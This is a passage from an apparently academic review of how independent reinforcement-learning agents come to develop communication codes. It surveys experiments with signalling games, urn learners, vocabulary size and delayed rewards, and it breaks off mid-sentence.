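| Both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.14 |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs. In digit summing, a run counted as successful if its final reward was above 0.2. With no successes in 50 unaided runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0 to 7%.

The unaided agents probably did not fail because an entropy bonus kept their messages random. The researchers tried bonuses from 0 to 0.3 for both messages and actions, and no combination did better than not communicating. However, the two goals also make the agents' behaviour more consistent, so the experiment does not separate the difficulty of joint exploration from that of noisy learning signals.

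A third kind of help is to reward a speaker for sending messages that change another agent's action, as *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does. The reasoning is that a listener can ignore worthless messages, so a speaker can gain influence only by being informative. When Eccles and colleagues gave their speaker this reward, none of the 50 digit-summing runs succeeded.

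The messages that most influence a listener need not have anything to do with what the speaker sees. If a listener reacts strongly to one symbol, a speaker rewarded for influencing it can earn that reward by sending the symbol every time. The case for this reward depends on the listener already responding to useful messages and ignoring useless ones, which untrained listeners do not do.

### Codes that stop halfway

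The second test, Treasure Hunt, takes place on a map with one horizontal tunnel at the top and another at the bottom. Four vertical tunnels run down from the top one and end just above the bottom one. Treasure lies at the lower end of one vertical tunnel. One agent, the collector, starts at the top and can fetch the treasure, but it sees only a small area around itself. The other agent, the finder, moves along the bottom tunnel, where it can see the treasure but not reach it. At each of 500 steps, each agent can send one of five symbols. Both get a reward of 1 whenever the collector reaches the treasure, which then reappears in a random vertical tunnel.

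The researchers counted a run as successful if its final reward was above 13, the best result in 50 runs without a channel. Unaided runs succeeded 28% of the time, so separate learners sometimes find a code even in a long task. With both extra goals, 94% of runs succeeded.

Many of these codes were incomplete. In a typical run with both goals, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. When it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. The collector had to search the other three tunnels itself. In the best run, the finder's symbols gave some information about several tunnels.

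Eccles and colleagues also checked that the collector responded to the finder's messages. After the first 100 steps, they replaced those messages with a constant symbol that indicated a particular tunnel. In the typical run, the collector then got near the bottom of that tunnel in an average of 36 steps, compared with 101 when the finder sent its own messages. This is much more direct evidence of communication than a high reward.

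A partial code can trap agents for the same reason silence can. To report on a second tunnel, the finder has to leave the first one and use another symbol. Until the collector learns what that symbol means, the finder has given up a useful report for one the collector can't use. Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, describe a similar trap, in which a speaker sends the same message in two different states and most attempts to separate them lower the reward.

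They tested the signalling goal in a game where one agent knows a three-letter sequence and guides another agent's guesses. With discrete messages and no gradients passing between the agents, speakers that learned only from the reward scored 0.69 on average over 30 runs. Speakers trained only on the signalling goal scored 0.55, and those trained on both scored 0.78. The goal therefore helped most when combined with the reward, from which the speaker could learn which differences mattered.

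Other researchers have had mixed results with Eccles and colleagues' approach. Lin and colleagues measured how much agents gained from having a channel. In their image-naming task, the extra goals raised this gain only from 0.017 to 0.060. In RedBlueDoors, where agents must open a red door before a blue one, they raised it from −0.030 to 0.552.

### An unequal comparison

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* compares agents that learn a code from scratch with agents that get a better starting point. In both cases, two agents in a grid world have to reach different goals and see only the cells near them. In the first system, each agent learns to send a single bit per step. In the second, each agent imagines its next three moves and compresses this plan into a message.

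| Grid | No channel | Single learned bit | Compressed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The paper calls the second system engineered communication and concludes that it scales better than a code learned from scratch. But the second system's messages have eight parts, each with eight possible symbols, or 24 bits per step compared with 1. The gap could therefore come from the size of the messages. The planning network might also have helped the agents act, independently of their messages.

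When the researchers gave the first system a larger vocabulary or several symbols per step, almost every version failed to reach even 1% success. The system worked only with a single symbol that had two or three possible values. The agents also failed when each could see only its partner's goal, even though this made communication necessary for success. These results suggest that the first system's main problem was learning to use a channel of any size.

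Calling the second system "engineered" is also misleading. Its designers chose what to base the messages on, but the agents still had to learn what the symbols meant, using a policy-gradient method and the task reward. Learning may have been easier because a message computed from a plan varies with the plan from the start.

### Two senders with the same four symbols

Chauhan and Bera (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* by giving both senders the same vocabulary. In each of three tasks with simulated robots, one agent observes which of four possible targets is correct, and the other has to act on it. Every message is one of four symbols, or 2 bits. The engineered sender follows a script that assigns a fixed symbol to each target, so only the listener has to learn the code. With the learned sender, both agents have to learn a code from scratch.

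The tasks differ in how strongly the agents are physically coupled, meaning how much one agent's movements affect the other:

- In the uncoupled task, a drone sees which sector holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there.
- In the partly coupled task, two robot arms grip a bar and carry it to a target that only one of them can see. The researchers also hid the bar and the partner's hand from the other arm, which could otherwise have followed their movement.
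- In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoid robots carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going.

| Sender | Uncoupled | Partly coupled | Rigidly coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, 2 bits | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Learned, 2 bits | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| Silence | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |

Each score is the average success rate over 25 training runs. The humanoids did not need messages, but the ground vehicle did, and every kind of channel worked for it. Without messages, the vehicle learned to stand still, although a simple script that drove to a random sector succeeded 24.2% of the time. Compared with that script, the learned code raised the success rate by about 74 percentage points.

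In the partly coupled task, the engineered sender beat the learned one by 0.374 (±0.125). The learned sender's advantage over silence was 0.068 (±0.163), which could easily be due to chance. Four symbols were enough for the task, because the engineered sender also used four.

Chauhan and Bera label the learned sender a version of DIAL, so it learned from the listener's gradients as well as by trial and error. They also tested RIAL, which gets no such gradients, and it did better than the learned sender in the partly coupled task. RIAL scored 0.691, significantly above silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender. A second system with a differentiable channel scored 0.486, no better than silence. A lack of gradients between agents therefore cannot be the only cause of the failure.

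RIAL also scored 0.998 in the uncoupled task, while agents trained with the extra goals of Eccles and colleagues scored 0.931. Help with exploration may be unnecessary, or slightly harmful, when the message is the listener's only source of information. But the three tasks differ in more than physical coupling, so the results do not show that coupling alone determines when learning fails.

The uncoupled task also let each pair develop its own code. Chauhan and Bera paired speakers and listeners from different runs in all 600 possible combinations. Success fell from 0.980 with familiar partners to 0.144 with unfamiliar ones, worse than the script that guessed a sector.

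The codes differed in more than which symbol stood for which sector. Even the best relabelling of the symbols that Chauhan and Bera found left at least 77% of the gap. The learned symbols carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction in which the vehicle had to steer, so their meaning could change as the vehicle moved. Agents trained in separate runs can apparently learn codes that divide up the world differently, as well as codes that use different names for the same things.

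### Is discovery what fails?

Chauhan and Bera consider three explanations for the failure in the partly coupled task. The channel might be unable to represent a good code, or the agents might find a code and lose it, or never find one. To decide between these, they took the agents from each finished run with the engineered sender and replaced that scripted sender with an untrained speaker. The listener already understood a four-symbol code, and the speaker had to learn to use it.

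This "warm start" raised the learned sender's success rate from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same. The engineered sender was still ahead by 0.079, but this difference was not statistically significant. Chauhan and Bera conclude that a learned sender can represent a good code and keep it through further training, so the problem is discovering one.

Besides changing the listener's understanding, the warm start gave both arms their motor skills and a trained critic. They then trained for another 15 million steps on top of the original 15 million. Chauhan and Bera accept that this inflates the improvement of 0.295, but argue that it doesn't affect their reasoning by elimination.

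That reasoning works only if the list of explanations is complete. Another possibility is that the agents had trouble learning to carry the bar while their messages were still unreliable. Silent runs and runs with a learned sender both fell into two clusters, one with high success and one with low. Some pairs therefore solved the task without messages, which suggests that much of the variation came from something other than the code.

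A lack of motor skill alone can't explain the failure either. Agents with the engineered sender also started with untrained arms and had only 15 million steps, yet most of their runs solved the task. Their speaker's symbols, however, had meaning from the start. It remains unclear whether agents with a learned sender needed an interpreter, more practice at carrying, or more time.

Agents that start from scratch may need more training time. The learned sender used only one symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps, and Chauhan and Bera mention a channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 but reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. They did not try training agents from scratch for longer. A better test would be to train such agents for 30 million steps, and also to give some agents the inherited motor skills but erase the listener's knowledge of the symbols. If those agents did badly, it would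 show that knowing the symbols was what mattered.

The warm start is also weak evidence against the possibility that agents starting from scratch found codes and then lost them. It shows that a speaker can keep a code when the listener already understands it well, but an early code between two beginners is much more fragile.

All these agents learned with PPO or close relatives of it. A centralised critic did not help, since the learned sender scored 0.531 in 11 runs with MAPPO. Calvano and colleagues used a different learning rule, Q-learning, and their sender learned to communicate with a receiver that always responded optimally. Their game involved no motor skills, so it supports the view that a speaker can learn if the listener's half of the problem is already solved. The experiment by Bogin and colleagues with fixed random codes supports the view that a listener can learn if the speaker's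 half is already solved, at least in simple tasks. The need to discover both halves together is therefore the most plausible explanation for much of the gap, but the warm start does not show how much.

### Finding the channel first

Most experiments give agents a channel that always works. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023), the agents have to find the channel first. A receiver must leave a room through one of two exits, and only a sender in another room knows which is correct. The sender's messages arrive only if both agents are standing in working phone booths, and the sender's room also has two booths that don't work. The reward is 1 for the correct exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

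When messages work only from certain booths, both agents have to reach the right places before a message can have any effect, which adds another coincidence to the search. None of the standard methods found the working booth within the 20 steps of an episode, and all of them ended up guessing. These methods included QMIX and MAA2C, which use centralised training, and one that rewards social influence. An influence reward cannot guide a sender to a booth when the sender's messages have no influence anywhere else.

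The failure of these methods reveals little about how hard the code itself was to learn, because the agents never got to use the channel. The researchers' own method splits the problem in two. In the first stage, it adds a bonus to the reward:

R′ = R + β I(A¹, O²).

I(A¹, O²) is the mutual information between the sender's action and what the receiver observes next, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is positive only where the sender can change what the receiver sees, so it leads both agents to the booths. During this stage, each agent learns as if the other's past actions had been random, which stops them from settling on a code too early. Replacing this method with ordinary Q-learning made the final results considerably worse.

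In the second stage, the agents developed a code with DIAL and did much better than guessing. When Lo and colleagues kept the bonus but left out DIAL, the agents went back to guessing. Access to the channel was therefore not enough for agents that learned only from the reward, even though the code had to distinguish just two exits. These results come from only four training runs per method. The bonus also requires a simulator that can compute what the receiver would have seen if the sender had acted differently, so agents learning separately in the real world could not calculate it.

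## When does a code arise with nothing to ground it?

In many tasks, agents are unlikely to succeed if they must learn to send and interpret signals at the same time, but some manage it without help. The clearest examples learn by drawing balls from urns and are far simpler than neural networks. They share no parameters, start with meaningless signals and are told only whether each round succeeded, so they are a direct test of whether grounding has to come first.

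### Learning with urns

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, analysed such learners in a game equivalent to the two-door game with equal odds. The speaker has an urn for each door, and each urn starts with one ball marked "a" and one marked "b". The listener has an urn for each letter, with one ball marked "left" and one marked "right". A round has three steps:

1. The speaker sees the prize, draws a ball from the urn for that door and sends the letter on the ball.
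2. The listener draws a ball from the urn for that letter and opens the door named on the ball.
3. Both agents put their balls back. If the listener found the prize, each agent adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used. After a failure, nothing changes.

The first three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Prize | Letter | Door opened | Change to the urns | Chance of success in the next round |
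|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | "a" | Right | Speaker's right urn: 2 "a", 1 "b". Listener's "a" urn: 1 left, 2 right | 0.51 |
| 2 | Left | "a" | Right | None | 0.51 |
| 3 | Left | "b" | Left | Speaker's left urn: 1 "a", 2 "b". Listener's "b" urn: 2 left, 1 right | 0.56 |

The agents began with a 0.50 chance of success. After the third round, the speaker favours one letter for each door with probability 2/3, and the listener reads each letter the same way with probability 2/3. They succeed if both follow this code or both depart from it, so the chance is

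(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

After each success, both agents add a ball for the same pairing to their urns. In round 1, the speaker's new ball links the right door to "a" and the listener's links "a" to the right door. The two sets of urns therefore always match, even though neither agent can see the other's, so the agents cannot drift towards opposite codes. This match is not guaranteed for two neural networks with different random weights.

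To prove that these agents find a code, Argiento and colleagues track the quantity

Q = x(left, a) × x(right, b) − x(left, b) × x(right, a),

where x is the share of all the speaker's balls that carry a given letter in a given urn. Q is zero when both urns have the same mix of letters, which is babbling. After the three rounds above, it is (1 × 1 − 2 × 2)/36, or about −0.08. Whenever Q is not zero, the average effect of another round is to push it further from zero, until the agents reach a perfect code. Chance draws also stop it from settling at zero. The agents' success rate therefore approaches 1 with probability one, and each of the two codes is equally likely.

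A code can take a long time to arise this way. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 0.999, but in three runs it was still below 0.8. Those three also approached a perfect code when run for longer.

The result refutes the idea that agents need a common grounding before they can develop a code. But the urns make the other kind of grounding, a link between messages and the world, very easy to acquire, because the designer has already sorted the world into the states that matter and given the speaker a separate urn for each. A network that sees a picture or part of a long episode has to learn for itself which differences are worth reporting.

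### Partial codes

With more than two states, the same learners often settle on a code that works only some of the time. Barrett counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 0.8 after a million rounds.

| Equally likely states and signals | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

The eight-state figure seems to use a stricter cutoff, because it equals the share of runs that finished below 0.875. Since 54.8% of all runs finished between 0.75 and 0.875, most of the failures were probably codes that succeed in about seven states out of eight, which would pass a cutoff of 0.8. None of the 1,000 eight-state runs finished below 0.5, while guessing would score 0.125.

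In the three-state game, every failed run ended in the same kind of code. In the three-door version, the speaker might send either "a" or "c" when the prize is on the left, and "b" when it is in the middle or on the right. In one of Barrett's runs, the speaker split its two synonyms 56% to 44%. After the shared signal, the listener chose one of the two possible states 62% of the time and the other 38%. The success rate is

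(1 + 0.62 + 0.38) / 3 = 2/3,

and it would be the same for any other split.

The agents have a spare signal, but neither can put it to use alone. If the speaker starts sending "c" for the right door, the listener still opens the left one. If the listener starts opening the right door after "c", it picks the wrong door because the speaker still sends "c" only when the prize is on the left. Two agents that already communicate therefore face the joint exploration problem again.

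Argiento and colleagues had seen such codes in simulations but doubted that they were stable, because these learners converge so slowly. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, settled the question for any number of equally likely states by proving that the expected reward rises on average and that the agents end up with a code that divides the states and signals into separate groups. Each group has either one state with one or more signals, or one signal with several states. If there are K states and d groups, the long-run success rate is d/K. Every code of this form has a positive probability of being the final one, so some runs will never reach a perfect code.

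Barrett's longer runs are consistent with this. The failure rate with four states was 32.1% after 10,000 rounds, 21.9% after a million and 19% after 100 million, although the last figure comes from only 100 runs. The theorem also contradicts Barrett's conjecture that the success rate never settles below one half when there are enough signals. With eight states, a code with only two groups has a chance of forming, though evidently a very small one, and it would succeed a quarter of the time.

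### Uneven odds

Partial codes are a limited failure because they still carry information. When some states are much more common than others, urn learners can end up ignoring the channel altogether. Argiento and colleagues saw this in simulations of the two-state game, where the listener sometimes settled on the act that suits the more likely state. Barrett varied the probabilities of the states in the three-state game and ran each version 100 times.

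| Probabilities of the three states | Perfect code | Partial code | No better than ignoring messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 63% | 37% |

The signals are equally arbitrary in every version, so a lack of grounding cannot explain why the agents nearly always find a perfect code in the first and never do in the last. The listener's default choice can explain it, because always choosing the most common state earns 0.33 in the first version and 0.8 in the last.

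Models of evolving populations have similar problems. According to Skyrms, both Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, and Pawlowitsch proved that some populations end in partial codes even when three states are equally likely. In simulations this happened in 4.7% of cases. Pawlowitsch (2006), *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, is an early version of the second proof. Jaeger (2008) found that some populations also end in suboptimal codes when states differ in probability and signals in cost. Skyrms later wrote "I was wrong" about his 1996 claim that the emergence of meaning was a "moral certainty".

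### A different rule, the same signals

The learning rule matters as much as the game. Barrett tried removing a ball after each failure, which helps agents forget a poor convention. With four states, this raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%, but removing two balls lowered it to 76.0%. With eight states, removing even one ball hurt if agents gained only one for a success. The share of runs with a success rate of at least 0.875 fell from 40.6% to 18.5%, but that share rose to 88.8% when agents gained two balls for a success and lost one for a failure. Early failures are so common with eight states that heavy punishment erases what agents learn from their few successes.

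Imperfect memory helped more reliably. When Barrett multiplied the weight of every kind of ball by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after each round, all 100 runs approached a perfect code with three, four and eight states. Adding noise to the signals alone did not help. Providing one more signal than needed did, cutting the failure rate with three states from 12% to 1.5%.

In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer (2025) proved that a modified urn rule reaches a perfect code for any number of states, whatever the probabilities of those states. The speaker has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that name states. It goes through its signals in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn and sends the first signal whose ball matches the state it sees. If none matches, it stays silent. The listener chooses among its acts in the same way.

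Once a signal's urn is full of balls for one state, the speaker will rarely use that signal for another, so two states are unlikely to keep sharing it. One simulation had five states, one of which had a probability of only 0.013. After 10 million rounds, 99.1% of the 10,000 runs had a better than 99.9% chance of success. Different runs often settled on different codes, so the rule does not fix the meanings in advance.

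### Neural networks that find a code

Urn learners treat every state and signal separately, which is impossible with photographs or long histories. Some neural networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still develop a code, most clearly in referential games, where the listener only has to choose which of several candidate objects the speaker is describing.

In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, the speaker describes a photograph with ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The two agents learn with REINFORCE, using separate networks and critics. Both get 1 if the listener picks the right image and −1 otherwise, and the listener is never told which image was right. After training with 1,024 candidates, the agents identify new images with 99% accuracy among 1,024 candidates and 97% among 4,096, with almost no variation between ten training runs.

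An untrained listener picks the right image about once in 1,024 attempts, so successes should be very rare at first. Learning probably gets started because even a crude distinction helps. If the messages only sort the images into two equal groups, a listener that uses them correctly has 512 candidates left and is twice as likely to be right. Each further distinction improves the odds, and the listener has no default choice that would do as well without the messages.

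The agents also had help with seeing, because both received images as useful features extracted by the same pre-trained network. The listener scored each candidate by how well its features matched those of the message. The agents still had to agree on what the symbols meant, but they did not have to learn from rewards alone how to perceive the images or that they should compare them with the messages.

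In a version where the listener was told the right answer, the agents learned faster but ended with lower accuracy. The extra information was not necessary for a code to form in this game.

### Navigation

Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, trained a speaker and a listener with even less in common. They have separate networks and share only the reward, which is 1 if the listener reaches a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. The speaker sees where the goal is and sends one symbol at the start of each episode. The listener starts at the centre and observes its own position. The speaker learns the value of each symbol for each goal, and the listener uses Q-learning. Episodes end at random, after 3, 5 or 10 steps on average depending on the version.

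The agents came close to the best possible reward and did about as well as a single agent that could see the goal. With four symbols, each one might stand for a room or a quarter of the grid, and the listener swept through that area until it found the goal. With nine, many symbols stood for a shortest path. In versions with five speakers, replacing one speaker's symbol with a random one cut performance by 28% to 88%, which shows that the listener used the messages. But Kajić and colleagues report results for the learning and exploration rates that worked best, so the study does not show how often an untuned pair would succeed.

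Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, used a larger grid world called BabyAI. The listener has an instruction to go to a particular object but sees only its own cell and the one in front of it, while the speaker sees the whole grid. They conclude that established reinforcement learning methods, in this case PPO, are enough for a code to emerge.

The speaker in this study does not learn from the task reward, however. Its reward for a message m is the listener's own estimate of how well the episode will go after receiving it:

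V_speaker(s) = γ V_listener(s | m).

The listener's critic gives the speaker an immediate score for every message, even if the listener is many steps from its goal. The speaker therefore needs access to that critic during training, which rules out fully decentralised training.

With a message at every step, the score helped the agents reach the object almost as quickly as a listener that could see the whole grid. The benefit shrank as messages became rarer, down to one per episode of up to 64 steps. Unger and Bruni suspect that the listener's estimates were less accurate over longer intervals.

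### Fully independent agents

In *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, Artaud and colleagues (2024) gave each agent its own Q-network and a second network that turns its observations into messages. The agents share a team reward but no parameters. An agent's Q-network normally receives only the other agents' messages, so its errors never reach the agent's own message network, and the message network never learns.

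One solution is to feed each agent's message into its own Q-network as well. The message network then learns to produce messages that help its own agent predict rewards. It gets no correction from the listeners, which have to learn to interpret the messages.

In a hunting game, four predators chase two prey and lose reward if one of them attacks alone. Independent agents earned a positive reward only when they could send messages. In a StarCraft battle that agents could win without messages, adding a channel made almost no difference. Each result is an average of only three runs.

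These agents are less independent than the paper's title suggests. When they train on stored episodes, they all replay the same ones and generate new messages for them with their current networks. This keeps listeners from learning from outdated messages, but agents that learned separately in the real world would have to coordinate their training to do it.

Learned messages may also have contributed little to the hunting result. Even an untrained message network passes on some information about what its agent sees, and Bogin and colleagues' experiment with random codes showed that a listener can learn to read a fixed code. Pina and colleagues compared agents with and without a channel, but did not include agents whose message networks stayed untrained.

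| Study | Shared parameters | Shared critic | Reward | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argiento and colleagues, Barrett | No | No critic | Same for both | States already separated |
| *Implicit Repair* | No | No | Same for both | Same pre-trained image network |
| Kajić and colleagues | No | No critic | Same for both | Short episodes, selected settings |
| Unger and Bruni | No | Listener's estimate rewards the speaker | Different | Immediate score for each message |
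| Pina and colleagues | No | No | Same for all | Messages updated during replay |

### What the successes have in common

Most of these tasks have short episodes, a reward soon after the message and no good way to succeed without communicating. So did the robot arena, where a ground vehicle depended entirely on a drone for directions. Barrett's results with uneven odds support the last condition especially well, because the agents did worse as the default improved.

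None of the three conditions is strictly necessary. BabyAI agents can complete every episode without messages, which only save time, and their episodes can be long. The listener's estimate compensates for both by giving the speaker an immediate reward. In Treasure Hunt, which lasts 500 steps, separate learners found a code in 28% of runs without such help.

The three conditions are not sufficient either. The digit-summing task of Eccles and colleagues lasts one step, rewards the agents immediately, and yields a reward of only 0.1 without communication. Separate learners failed in all 50 runs, although they used REINFORCE, which worked in the referential game.

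The difference may come from what the listener has to do with a message. In an urn game, linking a message to an act is enough to start a code, but in digit summing it is almost no help. If the listener answers "9" whenever it receives a particular symbol, and its own digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the listener will be right one time in ten whichever digit the speaker saw. The speaker therefore has no reason to reserve the symbol for any digit. The symbol becomes useful only once the listener combines it with its own digit, and the listener cannot learn to do that until the symbol is informative.

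This obstacle was smaller for the successful networks. In the referential game, the listener was built to compare the message with each candidate. In the navigation task, the listener always started from the same place, so it could link a symbol directly to a first move. Giving the listener in the digit task the same digit in every round would test this explanation. The task would then be an ordinary signalling game with ten equally likely states, and separate learners should find at least a partial code.

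## Does the problem grow with longer tasks, larger vocabularies and more agents?

Lin and colleagues write that the grounding problem becomes "even more pronounced" with longer tasks, larger vocabularies and more agents, but none of their experiments changes one of these factors while keeping the rest of the task the same. In one task, two agents have 5 steps to name each other's pictures. In another, two agents have 2,048 steps to open a pair of doors, and in the last, three agents have 512 steps to find a goal. All three tasks use the same message format. Agents that learned their messages from rewards gained no clear benefit from the channel in any of the tasks, so the results don't show a trend either.

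The claim therefore needs other support. Some comes from counting the possible codes, and more comes from other researchers' experiments, although few of those experiments isolate a single factor.

### Counting codes

Suppose there are K states, K messages and K actions, with one correct action for each state. A deterministic speaker picks one of K messages for each of K states, so it has K^K possible policies. The listener has the same number, which makes K^(2K) pairs. In a perfect code the speaker uses a different message for every state, which it can do in K! ways, and only one listener policy fits each of these. The share of pairs that are perfect codes is

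K! / K^(2K).

| States, messages and actions | Pairs of policies | Perfect codes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 729 | 6 | 0.82% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 24 | 0.037% |
| 10 | 10^20 | 3,628,800 | about 4 in 100 trillion |

Perfect codes clearly become rare, but here the number of states grows along with the vocabulary. Now keep the number of states at K and increase only the number of messages, M. The speaker can choose K different messages in M!/(M − K)! ways out of M^K. The listener has to respond correctly to those K messages and can do anything after the others. The share becomes

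M! / [(M − K)! × M^K × K^K].

With four states, the share of perfect codes rises from 0.037% for four messages to 0.16% for eight and 0.26% for 16, and it approaches 0.39% as the vocabulary grows. It rises because a speaker that picks messages at random is less likely to use the same one for two states when it has more messages. Perfect codes are therefore rare because there are many states to distinguish, and spare messages make them somewhat less rare.

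These shares are also a poor guide to how often learners succeed. Barrett's urn learners found a good code in most four-state runs, even though only about one in 2,700 pairs of policies is perfect. Each success made the next one more likely, so the learners didn't have to draw a complete code at random. A random pair of policies succeeds in 1/K of the states on average, whatever the size of the vocabulary, so extra messages don't make early successes rarer.

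### How spare messages help and hurt

Spare signals can keep agents out of partial codes. If two states share a signal, the speaker can try an unused signal for one of them without disrupting the rest of the code. A single extra signal made Barrett's three-state learners much less likely to fail. Extra signals don't guarantee success, however, because the theorem by Hu and colleagues on urn learners also covers games with more signals than states. With three states and four signals, the speaker can still end up using one signal for two states and the other three as synonyms for the third state. That code succeeds two thirds of the time.

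A larger vocabulary gives agents less practice with each message. In the two-door game with equal odds, a speaker needs about 5,000 rounds to test each of two messages 1,250 times in each situation, and would need 320,000 to test 128 messages as often. It may not have to test them all equally well, though. An untrained listener responds to different messages in slightly different ways, and a larger vocabulary makes it more likely that some of them already have a noticeable effect.

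The difficulty of learning a large vocabulary also depends on the form of the messages. A one-hot message is a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the message, so agents must learn each message separately. A bit string can contain any combination of zeros and ones, so ten positions give 1,024 messages instead of ten. Foerster and colleagues point out that DIAL, which passes gradients between agents, handles large vocabularies better than their trial-and-error system, RIAL, because it learns binary messages instead of using one-hot ones.

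Bit strings help most if each bit has its own meaning. A listener that has learned that the third bit indicates prey on the left can then interpret that bit in a new message. This works only if the speaker uses the bit consistently, and agents that learn separately would have to discover that consistent use too.

### Experiments with vocabulary size

Li and colleagues compared the two forms in several tasks. In the simplest, a program picks five agents from a group of 20 or 100, and each picked agent knows only its own number. Each pulls one of five levers, and the reward is the share of the levers that at least one agent pulled. Random choices earn

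1 − (4/5)^5 = 0.67

on average, and agents without a channel did about that well. With discrete messages, the reward generally rose with the vocabulary. Strings of 32 bits did best, although they allow about 4 billion different messages. One-hot messages got worse beyond a vocabulary of 128.

The pattern was similar in the hunting game with four predators, where 32-bit strings matched messages made of real numbers. It did not hold when three simulated robots had to carry a package together. Longer bit strings lowered the reward there, and one-hot messages worked best with a vocabulary of 32. With a vocabulary of 256, the robots did worse than robots that had no channel and could not sense one another.

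Positive listening in the hunting game also increased with vocabulary size. Li and colleagues measured it by training a separate network to predict a predator's action from the messages it had received. This is weaker evidence than changing a message and watching the response. If two predators are near the same prey, one predator's message may help predict the other's action even if the other ignores it. A larger vocabulary lets that message carry more detail. The gain in reward over silence is more convincing, but these agents shared parameters and, during training, an estimate of future reward based on the full state of the world.

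A sweep in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* comes closer to having agents learn separately. Ten agents with separate networks played a game in which the listener had to pick the right photograph of a face from ten. The researchers varied the vocabulary from 2 to 500 words and trained each population for 2 million interactions. In one version, every agent both spoke and listened. In the other, half the agents only spoke and half only listened. Agreement in the table is the probability that two agents use the same word for the same photograph in the same set.

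| Words available | Success, agents do both | Agreement, agents do both | Agreement, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | Over 90% | 81% |
| 100 | Over 96% | Over 81% | 18% |
| 500 | Over 96% | Over 81% | 6% |

With only two words, the agents succeeded 19.8% of the time. The maximum was 20%, because a listener that hears one of two words can identify at most two of the ten photographs. The low success rate therefore came from the small vocabulary, which the agents used almost fully.

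Agents that both spoke and listened settled on regularly using 31 to 35 words, no matter how many more were available. A vocabulary 14 times larger than they needed caused no visible harm. Agents with fixed roles also kept solving most of the games, but the speakers agreed less and less on which words to use. However, the listeners had extra help because they saw the right answer after every failure.

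Other games in which one agent describes an image or object to another show little sign of harm from larger vocabularies:

- *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) tested 42 combinations of vocabulary size, from 3 to 100, and message length. Performance depended little on the combination, though vocabulary mattered more than length.
- In *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020), agents reached an accuracy of at least 0.95 in every run, with vocabularies of 6, 13 and 27.
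- *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021) went up to 4,096 symbols. Larger vocabularies changed little, smaller ones lowered accuracy slightly, and the agents stopped at about 2,500 symbols in use.
- In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), agents found better codes with 8 or 12 symbols than with 4.
- Accuracy tended to rise with the size of the channel in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021), apart from some runs that failed.

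The best evidence for Lin and colleagues' claim comes from the grid world in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, where agents that learned a code from scratch managed with two or three symbols but almost always failed with more. That task combined a large vocabulary with movement and delayed rewards, whereas the listener in an image game answers at once. A larger vocabulary seems harmless or useful when feedback is quick and informative. It may be a serious obstacle when feedback is slow, but a single grid world is weak evidence for this.

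### A message now, a reward later

In a long task, many steps may pass between a message and the reward it leads to. By then, both agents have done other things that could have caused the success or failure. Working out which actions mattered is called the credit assignment problem, and it affects every kind of reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient learner makes everything it did in a successful episode more likely, including useless messages. A Q-learner passes the value of the reward back one step at a time, so it reaches early messages last.

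The two-door game with equal odds shows how a delay weakens the signal. If the listener follows the letter 51% of the time, the better letter has an advantage of 0.02, which the speaker needs about 1,250 trials of each letter to detect. Now suppose the listener also has to make ten moves to reach the door, gets each one right with probability 0.9, and loses the prize after any mistake. It completes the walk with probability

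0.9^10 = 0.35,

which shrinks the advantage of the better letter to 0.007. The speaker now needs about 5,900 trials of each letter. With 20 moves, it needs about 19,300.

This loss arises only because the listener has not yet learned to walk. Without grounding, the delay does more harm, because the speaker must use the same weak signal to learn what its letters will mean.

Foerster and colleagues tested delayed rewards with multi-step MNIST, a game named after a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two agents each see an image of a digit and exchange one bit per step for five steps. At the end, each agent names the other's digit, and each correct answer earns 0.5. The last bit arrives too late to use, which leaves four bits, or 16 possible sequences, for ten digits. Three bits would allow only eight sequences, so a perfect code has to use all four, and the listener has to remember and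 combine them.

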